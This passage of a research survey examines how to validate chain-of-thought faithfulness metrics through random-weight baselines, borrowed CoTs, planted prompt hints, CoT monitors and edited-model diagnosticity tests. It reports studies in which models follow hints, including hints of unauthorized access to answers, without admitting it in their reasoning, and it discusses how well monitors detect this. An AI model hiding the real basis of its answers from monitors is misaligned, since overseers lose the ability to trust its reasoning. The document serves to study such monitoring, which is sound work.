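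The judge is also a good baseline because it has no access to the model. If a metric that examines the model does no better than the judge, the access isn't helping. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. The tools answered questions such as which currency a country uses, based on the activity of a model that had processed text about the country. The baseline was an ordinary language model given only the text and the question.

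With Llama 3.1 8B, the better of two tools got 64% right on average, the same as the baseline. With Ministral 8B, it got 61% and the baseline got 68%. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the tools extract any information from the activity. The same doubt applies to a CoT benchmark on which a text-only judge does as well as metrics with access to the model, as can happen with Shen and colleagues' human labels.

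### Randomizing some of the layers

Partial randomization was informative for saliency maps because some maps changed little when the last layer was randomized. It would be less informative for corruption metrics. The last layer produces the probabilities, so randomizing it alone should reduce them to noise. The score would then fall at the first step, and randomizing further layers would add nothing. A judge's score would stay the same no matter how many layers were randomized.

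The right score for a randomized model is also unclear. When the upper layers are random, the trained lower layers keep working, as in Binder and colleagues' image classifiers. They might still encode the 13 cm and even begin the addition, while a random last layer makes the answer meaningless. The CoT would then describe part of the computation but not how the model reached its answer. If only a single middle layer is randomized, the model may behave much as before, because transformers have skip connections, as ResNets do. A valid score should then stay the same.

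*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests partly trained models as another comparison. A model from midway through training may assign sensible probabilities to the text and still be unable to use it, so a metric couldn't pass just because the outputs had become noise. But the tester would need independent evidence of which models use their steps, as with planted features.

Random weight changes could be more useful for checking the unlearning metric of Tutek and colleagues, which also changes the weights. A tester could change the weights by the same amount as unlearning a reasoning step does, but in a random direction, and count how often the answer flips. If it flips as often as it does after unlearning, the metric is measuring how fragile the answer is. Tutek and colleagues already check that answers to other questions stay the same, which rules out general damage to the model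 but not the possibility that this answer was easy to flip from the start.

### Scoring with another model

If a metric measures how well a CoT reflects the model's own process, the model that wrote the CoT should usually get a higher score than another model reading the same text. But a model can also follow reasoning it didn't write, in which case the borrowed CoT determines its answer. A high corruption score is then a correct measure of how much the answer depends on the CoT, but not of how faithful the CoT is.

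Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) provide the data for such a comparison in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, although they used borrowed CoTs to compare models fairly, not to test their metric. They gave six reasoning models their own CoTs as well as CoTs from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. They edited each CoT to include a misleading step, such as a restated list of options with the letters shifted by one. They scored a model as faithful if it either corrected the step and kept its conclusion or followed the step and changed its conclusion to match.

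The source of the CoT made little difference. On the harder of two question sets, one model scored 46.1% with borrowed CoTs and 46.5% with its own. Average scores were higher with the models' own CoTs in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, but never by more than 3.6 percentage points. Differences between models were much larger, with averages from 45.5% to 58.1% for borrowed CoTs on the harder set. The metric therefore seems to measure mainly how a model treats any reasoning it is given. But four of the six models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs and a fifth was built on one of those four, so some of the borrowed CoTs may have been close to what these models would have written themselves.

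Simulatability gives a more encouraging result. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps a predictor forecast the model's behavior. As a control, it used explanations by other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations consistently helped more, even when the other models were stronger. If the explanations helped only by arguing fluently for the answer, it wouldn't matter which model wrote them, so they must contain something specific to their author. This also supports the reply in defense of judges, because it shows that text can carry information about the model that wrote it, though it doesn't show that a judge can recognize which texts do.

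### A CoT from another question

If the tester keeps the model and the triangle question but replaces the CoT with one about the boiling point of water, the new text can't describe how the model found the perimeter. A valid metric should therefore give it the lowest possible faithfulness score.

When the CoT is borrowed from another question, a judge has the advantage because it can easily detect that the text is irrelevant. A corruption metric gives the correct low score only if the model ignores the text. If the borrowed CoT ends with "so the answer is B" and the model copies the B, removing the text will change the answer and produce a high score.

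*CASE* (2026) uses two measures, and neither would detect a model that copies whatever answer the CoT states. The first changes the CoT but keeps the question, and a changed answer counts as good. The second changes the question but keeps the CoT, and an unchanged answer counts as good. The copying model would score perfectly on both, even with a CoT from the wrong question.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) swapped the explanations between worked examples in a prompt. Accuracy usually fell, sometimes only modestly, and in one setting it rose slightly. However, the swapped explanations were part of the examples, and text that looks like the model's own reasoning may affect its answers more.

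Passing this test proves little about a judge, because a program that counts the words shared by the question and the CoT could also pass. A harder version would take the CoT from a similar question with the same answer, so that the judge couldn't detect the swap from the topic or the final letter.

### Random baselines elsewhere in interpretability

Researchers studying sparse autoencoders have already compared trained and random language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature has a clear meaning. Researchers score a feature by having a language model describe it based on passages that activate it, then testing whether the description can be used to identify the words that activate it.

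Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the original models and on several random versions, including some whose weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. As a further control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, even when a word was repeated. They scored 100 features for each autoencoder.

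For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for smaller models. Heap and colleagues found a likely reason for the overlap. Features in random models tended to respond to just one or a few words, such as "tasks", which made them easy to describe. Trained models also had features that responded to many different words with a common meaning, especially in later layers. The scores correctly reflected how well the descriptions fit the features, but they didn't show that the model had learned anything.

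*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* found the same problem with probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activity. At every layer of a trained BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of the network. This is presumably because even a random network preserves information about which words a review contains.

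These results suggest that some CoT metrics could fail a random-weight test even if they aren't text-only. CC-SHAP is a good candidate. A random model might give the nearest words the most influence over both the answer and the explanation, and the two lists of contributions would then agree because of word position rather than reasoning.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized part of the autoencoder. In some versions, they fixed either the features' directions or the patterns that activate them at random values. In a looser version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.

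| Test | Fully trained autoencoder | Best random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding a concept with a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The gaps are small, but the "random" directions could still move during training. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature while keeping the required similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction. The editing result depends on this movement, since the score was only about 0.56 with completely fixed directions. Full training was also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on finding concepts and 20 of 30 on editing.

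A separate test with artificial data gives more direct evidence against the usual scores. Korznikov and colleagues generated activity from 3,200 known features. Three of four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of these features but still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

The equivalent for a CoT metric would be to keep the model and randomize the metric's own choices. *ICE* (2026) does this for explanations that consist of words from the input, comparing the chosen words with random sets of the same size. Even with this baseline, the result can depend on how the tester removes the words that weren't chosen. In a film review example, "gorgeous" and "seductive" beat 92% of the random sets when the tester deleted the other words, but only 68% when the tester replaced them with different text.

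### The closest published controls

Five searches of preprints in 2026 found no study that randomizes a language model's weights to test a CoT metric. The searches didn't cover the wider web, so an informal test may exist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists failures on random networks for saliency maps, probes, autoencoders and circuit-tracing methods, but none for CoT.

The nearest equivalent is a set of controls by Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* They gave small Qwen3 models chains of made-up facts to follow, with each intermediate name written out as a step. They replaced a model's internal activity at one step with activity from a run in which that step had a different name. If the model used the step, its final answer should change to a predictable name.

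In the 4-billion-parameter model, this happened 76.9% of the time. Putting the same activity at a random position outside the steps gave a rate of 11.3%. Inserting a name from an unrelated problem made the model answer with that name in only 1–15% of cases. The effect therefore depends on both the place and the content of the change, which is much stronger evidence than a score merely changing with new weights.

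Editing the written name instead changed the answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its steps. However, some of the gap may come from their method, since replacing the activity for the original fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time.

Full weight randomization would add nothing, because the metric scores only runs with a correct answer in the right format, and a random model would produce almost none. A partial version could be informative. Replacing a step's activity had an effect at layer 8 but none by layer 20 of 36, probably because the model had already read the step by then. So scrambling a step's activity at layer 8 should lower a valid score, while scrambling it from layer 20 upward should leave the score unchanged.

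## Hints planted in the prompt

Changing a model's weights or swapping its CoT can show that a score responds to those changes. To check whether the score is right, a tester needs to know part of the true explanation in advance. With language models, testers usually arrange this by planting a hint in the prompt.

Adding a hint to the prompt is a planted-feature test, but it gives a weaker guarantee that the model used the feature than the best such tests for classifiers. Zhou and colleagues trained networks on random labels, so high accuracy proved that a network used the planted dot. Hints are given to a model that is already trained, and it may follow the hint, ignore it, or choose the hinted answer for other reasons. Unless the tester also trains the model to depend on the hint, the only evidence that the model used it is the change in the answer.

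### Results of hint experiments

Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023. They biased prompts in ways such as attributing an answer to an authority figure, and found that models' answers shifted while their CoTs rarely mentioned the cause. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For a group of more worrying hints, including a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

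CoTs that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, which is evidence against the idea that models leave hints out to keep their CoTs short. Anthropic also trained Claude on difficult math and coding problems, expecting it to mention hints more often if it relied more on its CoT. The rate of mentioning hints rose at first, then leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

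In *Lie to Me*, Young tested twelve open-weight models with the same kinds of hint and found much higher acknowledgment rates, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the variation. Both experiments included DeepSeek-R1, whose rate was 39% in the earlier one and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: the new hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the provider may have updated the model. The first two could raise the rate even if the model had not changed.

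Most hints appear in the user's message and state the answer outright. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) instead planted evidence of the user's preferences, such as political leanings. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference. It appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call, with the same wording in both places.

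In all 15 open-weight models tested, a decision to tailor the answer to a preference appeared in the CoT less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. It also appeared less often when the model had to infer the preference than when the preference was stated. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. A model's rate for one kind of hint is therefore a poor predictor of its rate for another.

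### What a changed answer proves

Suppose a model chooses B in 30% of runs without a hint, and in 60% of runs with a hint that points to B. Out of 100 runs with the hint, 60 end in B, and about 30 would have ended in B anyway. The hint therefore accounts for at least half of the 60:

(0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5

The true share could be higher, because the hint may also have turned the model away from B in some runs. In that case, the hint must have caused more than 30 of the 60 B answers. But a tester can't tell which of the B answers the hint caused.

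Guan, Wang and colleagues give an example in *Monitoring Monitorability* in which this minimum is well below the true share. Without the hint, a model guesses among four options and picks the hinted one 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint in 80% of runs and guesses in the rest, so it gives the hinted answer 85% of the time. By this calculation, at least 0.60/0.85, or 71%, of these answers are due to the hint, but the model followed the hint in 0.80/0.85, or 94%, of them. The figures differ because a model can follow a hint to an answer that it would have guessed anyway.

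This uncertainty affects the verbalization rate, because a faithful explanation needn't mention a hint that the model didn't use. In the first example, a model that mentioned the hint every time the hint changed its answer would do so in about 30 of the 60 cases, a verbalization rate of about 50%. The rest of its B answers would count as unfaithful, even though the hint hadn't changed them. Dropping the cases in which the unhinted answer was already B doesn't solve the problem, because the model still has a 30% chance of choosing B on the next run without using the hint.

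Chance changes in a model's answers are common enough to distort estimates of a hint's influence. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet answer 198 graduate-level science questions twice without any hint. The model got 52 questions wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. If the second prompt had included a hint to the right answer, all 16 could have been counted as influenced by it.

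A capable model is less likely to choose the hinted option by chance when that option is wrong. Young used hints to wrong answers and set the models to give their most likely output instead of sampling. Even so, one unhinted run per question can't show how often a model would have switched to the hinted option without the hint.

The problem is worse for helpful hints. Cornish and Rogers, in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but helpful hints in less than 2%. The model may tend to leave out helpful hints that it used. But it may also have solved some of the puzzles without using the hint, in which case leaving it out was not unfaithful.

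The experiment with user preferences has a similar weakness. Each cue favors one of two opposing sides, and between 43% and 58% of the scored answers took the favored side, depending on the condition. A model that took a side without regard to the cue would match it about half the time. Gema and colleagues excluded cases in which the model took a firm position without the cue, but this doesn't show that the cue decided which side the model took in the remaining cases. Some answers that seem to follow the user's preference without mentioning it may match it by chance.

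METR avoided most of these coincidences by changing the questions. Its researchers collected 199 hard math problems whose answers are positive integers, had the model write the number instead of choosing an option, and kept only the problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts without a clue. If the model then gave the right answer with a clue, it almost certainly used the clue. Guan and colleagues also recommend questions on which the model rarely gives the hinted answer without the hint. As that rate approaches zero, the minimum share approaches 100%, and individual responses can be labeled reliably.

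Reliable labels are especially important when the hint experiment is used to test another metric. Suppose a metric separates faithful from unfaithful CoTs perfectly, but a fifth of the CoTs labeled unfaithful are really coincidences. The metric would score these like the faithful ones, so its ranking of a coincidence against a faithful CoT would match the labels only half the time. Its AUROC would then be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A simple search for the word "professor" might score higher, because it is closer to how the tester assigned the labels.

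### Scoring groups of responses

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI avoid the problem by not labeling single responses. They run each question many times with the hint and many times without it. A monitor (another language model) then reads each CoT and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. They tell the monitor that every run included the hint, which is false for the unhinted runs, so that the two groups differ only in what the model wrote.

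Their score combines three numbers:

- Sensitivity compares the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags with the minimum share due to the hint. It is 1 if the monitor flags at least that share, and otherwise the first share divided by the second.
- Specificity with the hint is the share of runs that the monitor leaves unflagged when the hint was present but the model chose another answer.
- Specificity without the hint is the share of all unhinted runs that the monitor leaves unflagged.

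The score is sensitivity × √(specificity with the hint × specificity without it). In the example where a hint raises B from 30% to 60%, suppose the monitor flags 24 of the 60 B answers, none of the other 40 hinted runs, and 5 of 100 unhinted runs. It flagged 40% of the B answers and needed to flag 50%, so its sensitivity is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Its specificity is 1 with the hint and 0.95 without it, so the score is 0.78.

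This score allows fairer comparisons between models or monitors, but it doesn't measure whether the monitor flagged the right responses. The sensitivity would still be 0.8 even if the hint caused none of the 24 flagged answers. A weak hint also makes a perfect score easy to reach. If the hint raises the share of B answers only from 30% to 31%, the monitor needs to flag only one in 31 of them.

A monitor might also flag every response that mentions the hint and gives the hinted answer, whether or not the hint was the reason for the answer. To check for this, Guan and colleagues wrote responses by hand that mentioned the hint but gave the hinted answer for a different reason. Their monitor rarely flagged these responses. This control is similar to running a saliency method on a model that ignores the watermark.

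The method needs questions on which the hint has a clear effect, and these can be scarce. In August 2026, other researchers repeated the hint evaluation with three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, which had 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Most of the questions didn't qualify:

| Question set | Questions | Average share that qualified, across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition math) | 90 | 19–24% |
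| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 445 | 16–17% |
| MATH (competition-style math) | 500 | 3–5% |

Across 100 resamplings of the runs, only two to six of the MATH questions passed the filter every time. The questions that pass are also unusual, because the model has to be unsure enough for a hint to sway it. The filter keeps different questions for different models, so a difference between two models may partly reflect a difference in their questions. A stronger hint would keep more questions, but a hint that is strong for one model may be weak for another.

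### What counts as a mention

Even if the hint clearly caused the answer, someone has to decide whether the CoT acknowledges it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the 10,276 responses from *Lie to Me*. The two-stage classifier and a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave the overall rates of 82.6% and 69.7% mentioned earlier, and a search for 38 text patterns gave 74.4%. The size of the disagreement depends on the hint:

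| Hint | Cases | Two-stage classifier | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Tags in the prompt contain this answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

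With the professor hint, the two-stage classifier counted 883 responses as faithful that Sonnet counted as unfaithful, and only two went the other way. The two methods apply different standards. For example, a CoT might include the professor's opinion, a plan to check the problem independently, and then an argument that ends in the professor's wrong answer. A text search would accept this CoT because it mentions the professor. Sonnet was asked whether the CoT presented the hint as a reason for the answer, which this one does not.

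The two classifiers agreed on 56.5% of the professor cases, which is hardly better than chance. Because the two-stage classifier accepted almost everything, they would have agreed on about 53.7% even if their verdicts had been unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

(0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The highest kappa for any hint was 0.42, for the automatic grader.

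The choice of classifier also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of twelve under the two-stage classifier (98.9%) and seventh under Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. Seed-1.6-Flash comes last and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is in the top two under both classifiers. In *Lie to Me*, Young concluded from Sonnet's verdicts that models are least open about the two social-pressure hints, the professor and the earlier conversation. But the professor hint has the highest rate of any hint under the two-stage classifier, so that part of the conclusion depends on the classifier.

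Young doesn't claim that any of the classifiers is correct, and there were no human labels to compare them with. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* did compare the language model that judged mentions with the researchers' own labels, and the judge was weak. It agreed with the labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the CoTs that it said mentioned the hint really did, and it found only 31% of those that did. If all three figures come from the same sample, about 16% of the CoTs mentioned the hint, and a judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the researchers about 84% of the time. The researchers repeated their main tests using only CoTs that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

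Judges still disagree under a stricter definition. Gema and colleagues count a CoT only if it states a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference, since a CoT can note the preference and then argue for it without stating that decision. They scored every response with two judges from different companies. One judge gave higher rates for every model, although the two rankings were similar (rank correlation 0.85). The main findings about tools and raw material held under both judges, so comparisons between conditions may be more reliable than the rates.

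The rate also depends on which text the classifier reads, because reasoning models write a chain of thought (CoT) and then a separate answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both texts for keywords in 10,506 cases where the hint influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the CoT referred to the hint and the answer didn't. The reverse happened in 0.5%. A study that scores the final answer will therefore find far more omissions than one that scores the CoT.

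### Whether an omission makes a CoT unfaithful

If a CoT gives all the reasons for an answer, then removing a hint it doesn't mention from the prompt shouldn't change the answer. If removing the hint does change the answer, the CoT doesn't give all the reasons. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* accepts this reasoning but argues that it shows only that the CoT is incomplete. A transformer's computation is spread over many parts of the network, and any readable account of it has to leave things out.

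A CoT that mentions a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, may still misdescribe how the hint affected the answer, or whether it had any effect. The hint experiment can therefore detect when a CoT omits a hint that influenced the answer, but it can't establish that a CoT is faithful.

The main evidence for the incompleteness view is the mediation experiment described earlier, in which CoTs that didn't mention the hint still raised the probability of the hinted answer. But for Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, CoTs written when the hint was in tags made the hinted answer less likely on both datasets tested. In those cases the hint seems to have worked despite the CoT, so incompleteness doesn't describe the problem well.

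A second piece of evidence comes from sampling many CoTs for the same question. If *n* samples switch to the hinted answer and *c* of them mention the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen samples mentions it is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* averages this over questions. With the professor hint, the average for gemma-3-4b-it was close to 0.9 with 16 samples. The averages for two Llama models rose more slowly and stayed below 0.5. For hints in tags or patterns of black squares, extra samples made little difference in these small models. According to the paper, the steady rise with the professor hint suggests that many CoTs were incomplete rather than unfaithful, and random lapses would have produced similar growth for every kind of hint.

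The second part of this argument is weak, because different underlying rates are enough to produce the pattern. If each CoT has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 samples will include at least one mention 81% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, they will include one only 1.6% of the time, and the curve will look flat. The result shows that a model can mention the professor, but a reader usually sees only one CoT, which probably won't include the mention.

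METR approached the dispute by asking whether the model needed its CoT to use the hint. Its researchers wrote 131 clues, some of which stated the answer while others required work. In one, a note on a code change gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The researchers estimated how often each model could solve a clue without any written reasoning. In 21,272 runs with clues that a model could almost never solve that way, they found only three in which the CoT plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for working it out. Even in those three, the model may have solved the original problem instead of using the clue.

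This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. In one of METR's illustrations, a model writes in its CoT that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7, which is the calculation in the clue. The CoT counts as faithful because the steps are visible, even though its explanation of where they came from is false. Under a strict definition that requires the CoT to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful, even when the clues were difficult enough that they needed to write out the steps.

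The three kinds of hint that METR took from Anthropic's experiments were trivial for every model it tested, so the models could use them without writing anything down. Low mention rates for such hints are good evidence that a CoT can leave out an easily used influence, but much weaker evidence that a model could carry out a long calculation or plan without any sign of it in the CoT. Anthropic noted that its own experiment might have the same limitation, since its questions weren't hard enough to require a CoT.

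In the clue experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85% of the time, so the researchers used a prompt that pushed the models to use them. This may have made the models mention the clues more often too. The researchers also tested a detector that read the problem, the CoT and the answer but not the clue, which is closer to real monitoring, where nobody knows in advance what to look for. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. But the runs with clues used problems that the model couldn't solve, while the runs without them used problems that it sometimes could, so the detector may have responded partly to signs that the model was struggling.

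### Hints as a test of other metrics

Because hints provide at least rough labels, researchers also use them to check metrics that don't rely on hints. The two-model test in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, described earlier, used GPQA questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Four language models judged that the CoTs acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, so a good metric should rate Qwen3-8B as more faithful.

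Three of the metrics did: the two gradient scores and a measure of how uncertain another model remained about the answer after reading only the CoT. The metric that got the order wrong was a measure of necessity:

KL-Nec = *D*(*p*(answer | prompt, CoT) ‖ *p*(answer | prompt))

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Hiding the CoT shifted the answers less for Qwen3-8B, the model that mentioned hints more often.

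The paper concludes that KL-Nec alone is an unreliable guide to which model is more faithful, but the metric may have measured necessity correctly. Removing the CoT leaves the hint in the prompt, so a model that readily follows hints can still give the hinted answer, even if it always acknowledges the hint when it writes a CoT. Such a model would have a high verbalization rate and a low necessity score, and both would be accurate. Verbalization labels record whether a model discloses the hint, not whether its answer depends on the CoT, so they can't show that KL-Nec measures that dependence incorrectly.

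The successes are also modest evidence, because the test has only two models and a metric that ranked them at random would be right half the time. The differences were statistically significant across individual questions, but this shows only that the metric distinguishes the two models, which could differ in many ways. For example, the CoT's share of the total gradient could be higher for a model that writes longer CoTs. A stronger test would compare CoTs that acknowledge the hint with CoTs from the same model that don't.

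*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* comes closer to this by changing the prompt and keeping the model the same. Its metric uses a language model to map which steps of a CoT logically support which later steps. It then measures how much each step's probability depends on earlier steps, and calculates the share of this dependence that falls outside the mapped support. A high share counts as unfaithful. The answer score covers only the last step, and the global score covers the whole CoT.

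To test the metric, the researchers gave the model private information and told it not to acknowledge this in its CoT. One version gave the model its own earlier answer with an expert's endorsement, which should make the answer less faithful. Another gave it an outline of subgoals from its earlier CoT, which should affect the whole chain. These are the scores for Qwen3-30B, in percent:

| Dataset and score | Original prompt | Private answer | Private outline |
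|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, answer | 3.14 | 5.01 | 3.40 |
| MATH, global | 17.65 | 17.24 | 18.92 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, answer | 5.45 | 7.73 | 6.08 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, global | 25.97 | 24.22 | 32.84 |

The private answer raised the score for the answer but not the global score, and the outline raised the global score. This is better evidence than a single overall increase, because the researchers predicted where each change would appear. But most of the changes are small, so the metric may be useful for comparing averages but not for determining whether a particular CoT hides something.

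The test also doesn't establish that the model used the private information. The endorsed answer was the one the model had already given, so an unchanged answer isn't evidence of reliance. The instruction to keep something secret may also have altered how the model wrote. A control with the same instruction and irrelevant private information would help separate these effects. In a third version, the expert called the earlier answer wrong, and the researchers kept only cases in which the model changed its answer. Both scores rose there too, and the changed answers are at least some behavioral evidence that the private information had an effect.

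## Pairs of models edited to believe different facts

In their Causal Diagnosticity framework, Zaman and Srivastava edit a model to believe a new fact that should determine its answer. They then write one explanation that cites this fact and another that cites a different one. A good metric should score the first explanation higher. In a hint experiment, by contrast, the model writes the CoT and the tester has to work out whether the hint caused the answer.

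### From random scores to edited models

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, introduced diagnosticity to compare metrics for word-importance scores, the text equivalent of saliency maps. Such metrics can contradict each other. For one film review, one metric ranked LIME's explanation best of four and another ranked it worst. Diagnosticity is the probability that a metric *F* prefers the more faithful explanation in a pair:

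D(*F*) = P(*F* prefers *u* to *v* | *u* is more faithful than *v*)

This seems to require knowing which explanation is more faithful, which is what the metrics are meant to measure. Chan and colleagues used pairs whose order is very probably right. They proved, for example, that if each pair has less than a 5% chance of being in the wrong order, the measured diagnosticity is within 0.05 of the true value. The faithful explanation in each pair came from a method that examines the model, such as LIME or Integrated Gradients, and the unfaithful one gave every word a random number. Bastings and colleagues' tests with planted shortcuts showed that some of these methods are poor, but here they only have to be better than random numbers.

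A metric that removes the most important words and measures the drop in the answer's probability had a diagnosticity of 77% for BERT. A yes-or-no metric that checks whether removing the single most important word changes the answer had a diagnosticity of only 8%. Removing one word rarely changes the answer, so an explanation and its random counterpart usually both scored 0. Chan and colleagues counted these ties as failures, so the 8% doesn't mean that the metric preferred random explanations. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) later applied the same measure to similar metrics and found that their diagnosticity varied more between tasks than between explanation methods.

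To be useful for testing a metric, an unfaithful explanation has to be relevant and support the same answer, but give a reason that the model doesn't have. Random numbers have no good equivalent for a CoT. A metric could reject a string of random words just for being gibberish, and fluent text about something else is also too easy to reject.

### Same answer, different reasons

Zaman and Srivastava get such explanations by editing one copy of a model to believe that Rihanna is a researcher and another to believe that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "No" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second, and the reverse is true of "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer".

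The tester then picks one copy, say the researcher one, and has the metric score both explanations on it. If *u* is the explanation that fits this copy and *v* is the other one, the pair earns

- *d*(*u*, *v*) = 1 if *F*(*u*) > *F*(*v*),
- *d*(*u*, *v*) = 0.5 if *F*(*u*) = *F*(*v*),
- *d*(*u*, *v*) = 0 if *F*(*u*) < *F*(*v*).

Diagnosticity is the average of *d* over all pairs. Ties get half credit, so a metric that assigns scores at random, or always assigns the same score, gets 0.5. A metric that ranks 8 of 100 pairs correctly, ranks 4 wrongly and ties on 88 gets 0.52, compared with 0.08 under the older rule.

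The model, question and answer are the same for both explanations, so a difference in scores can come only from the text and how the model reacts to it. A text-only judge can't tell the copies apart and should score about 0.5, as with the two triangle models that wrote the same CoT.

### Four tasks and two ways to edit

| Task | Question | Facts in the two copies | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher / a lawyer | No |
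| Analogy | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to what? | The capital of France is Paris / Lyon | France |
| Object counting | How many of these are fruits: countertop, grape, kiwifruit? | The grape is a fruit and the countertop isn't / the reverse | 2 |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood, who has 7? | Baldwin has 3 / 4 | No |

The analogy and counting tasks have 1,000 questions each, and the multi-hop task has 200. GPT-4o wrote the altered facts and explanations for the multi-hop task, and the researchers checked them by hand. This task is meant to be the hardest for a metric because the two explanations share most of their words and steps.

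In their main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava used Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They edited the models through the prompt, listing the new facts above the question and telling the model to use them. The two "copies" are therefore the same network with different prompts. The new facts stay in the prompt while a corruption metric alters the CoT. In a further experiment, they used MEMIT, which changes the weights of layers that store facts. MEMIT needs each fact in a rigid form (subject, relation, object), so they couldn't use it for the multi-hop task.

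### Which metrics picked the right explanation

Each cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen and then for Gemma. Simulatability scores explanations given after the answer, while the other metrics score CoTs.

| Task | Filler tokens | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Paraphrasing | CC-SHAP | Simulatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.501 / 0.507 |
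| Analogy | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.534 / 0.859 | 0.590 / 0.639 | 0.535 / 0.430 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.501 / 0.501 |
| Object counting | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.499 / 0.500 |
| Multi-hop | 0.682 / 0.585 | 0.468 / 0.435 | 0.542 / 0.402 | 0.448 / 0.525 | 0.442 / 0.488 | 0.502 / 0.512 |

The filler tokens metric did best overall, winning 29 of its 32 head-to-head comparisons with the other four CoT metrics. Early answering, the runner-up, won 18. Filler tokens was also the only metric significantly above 0.5 for every task and both models.

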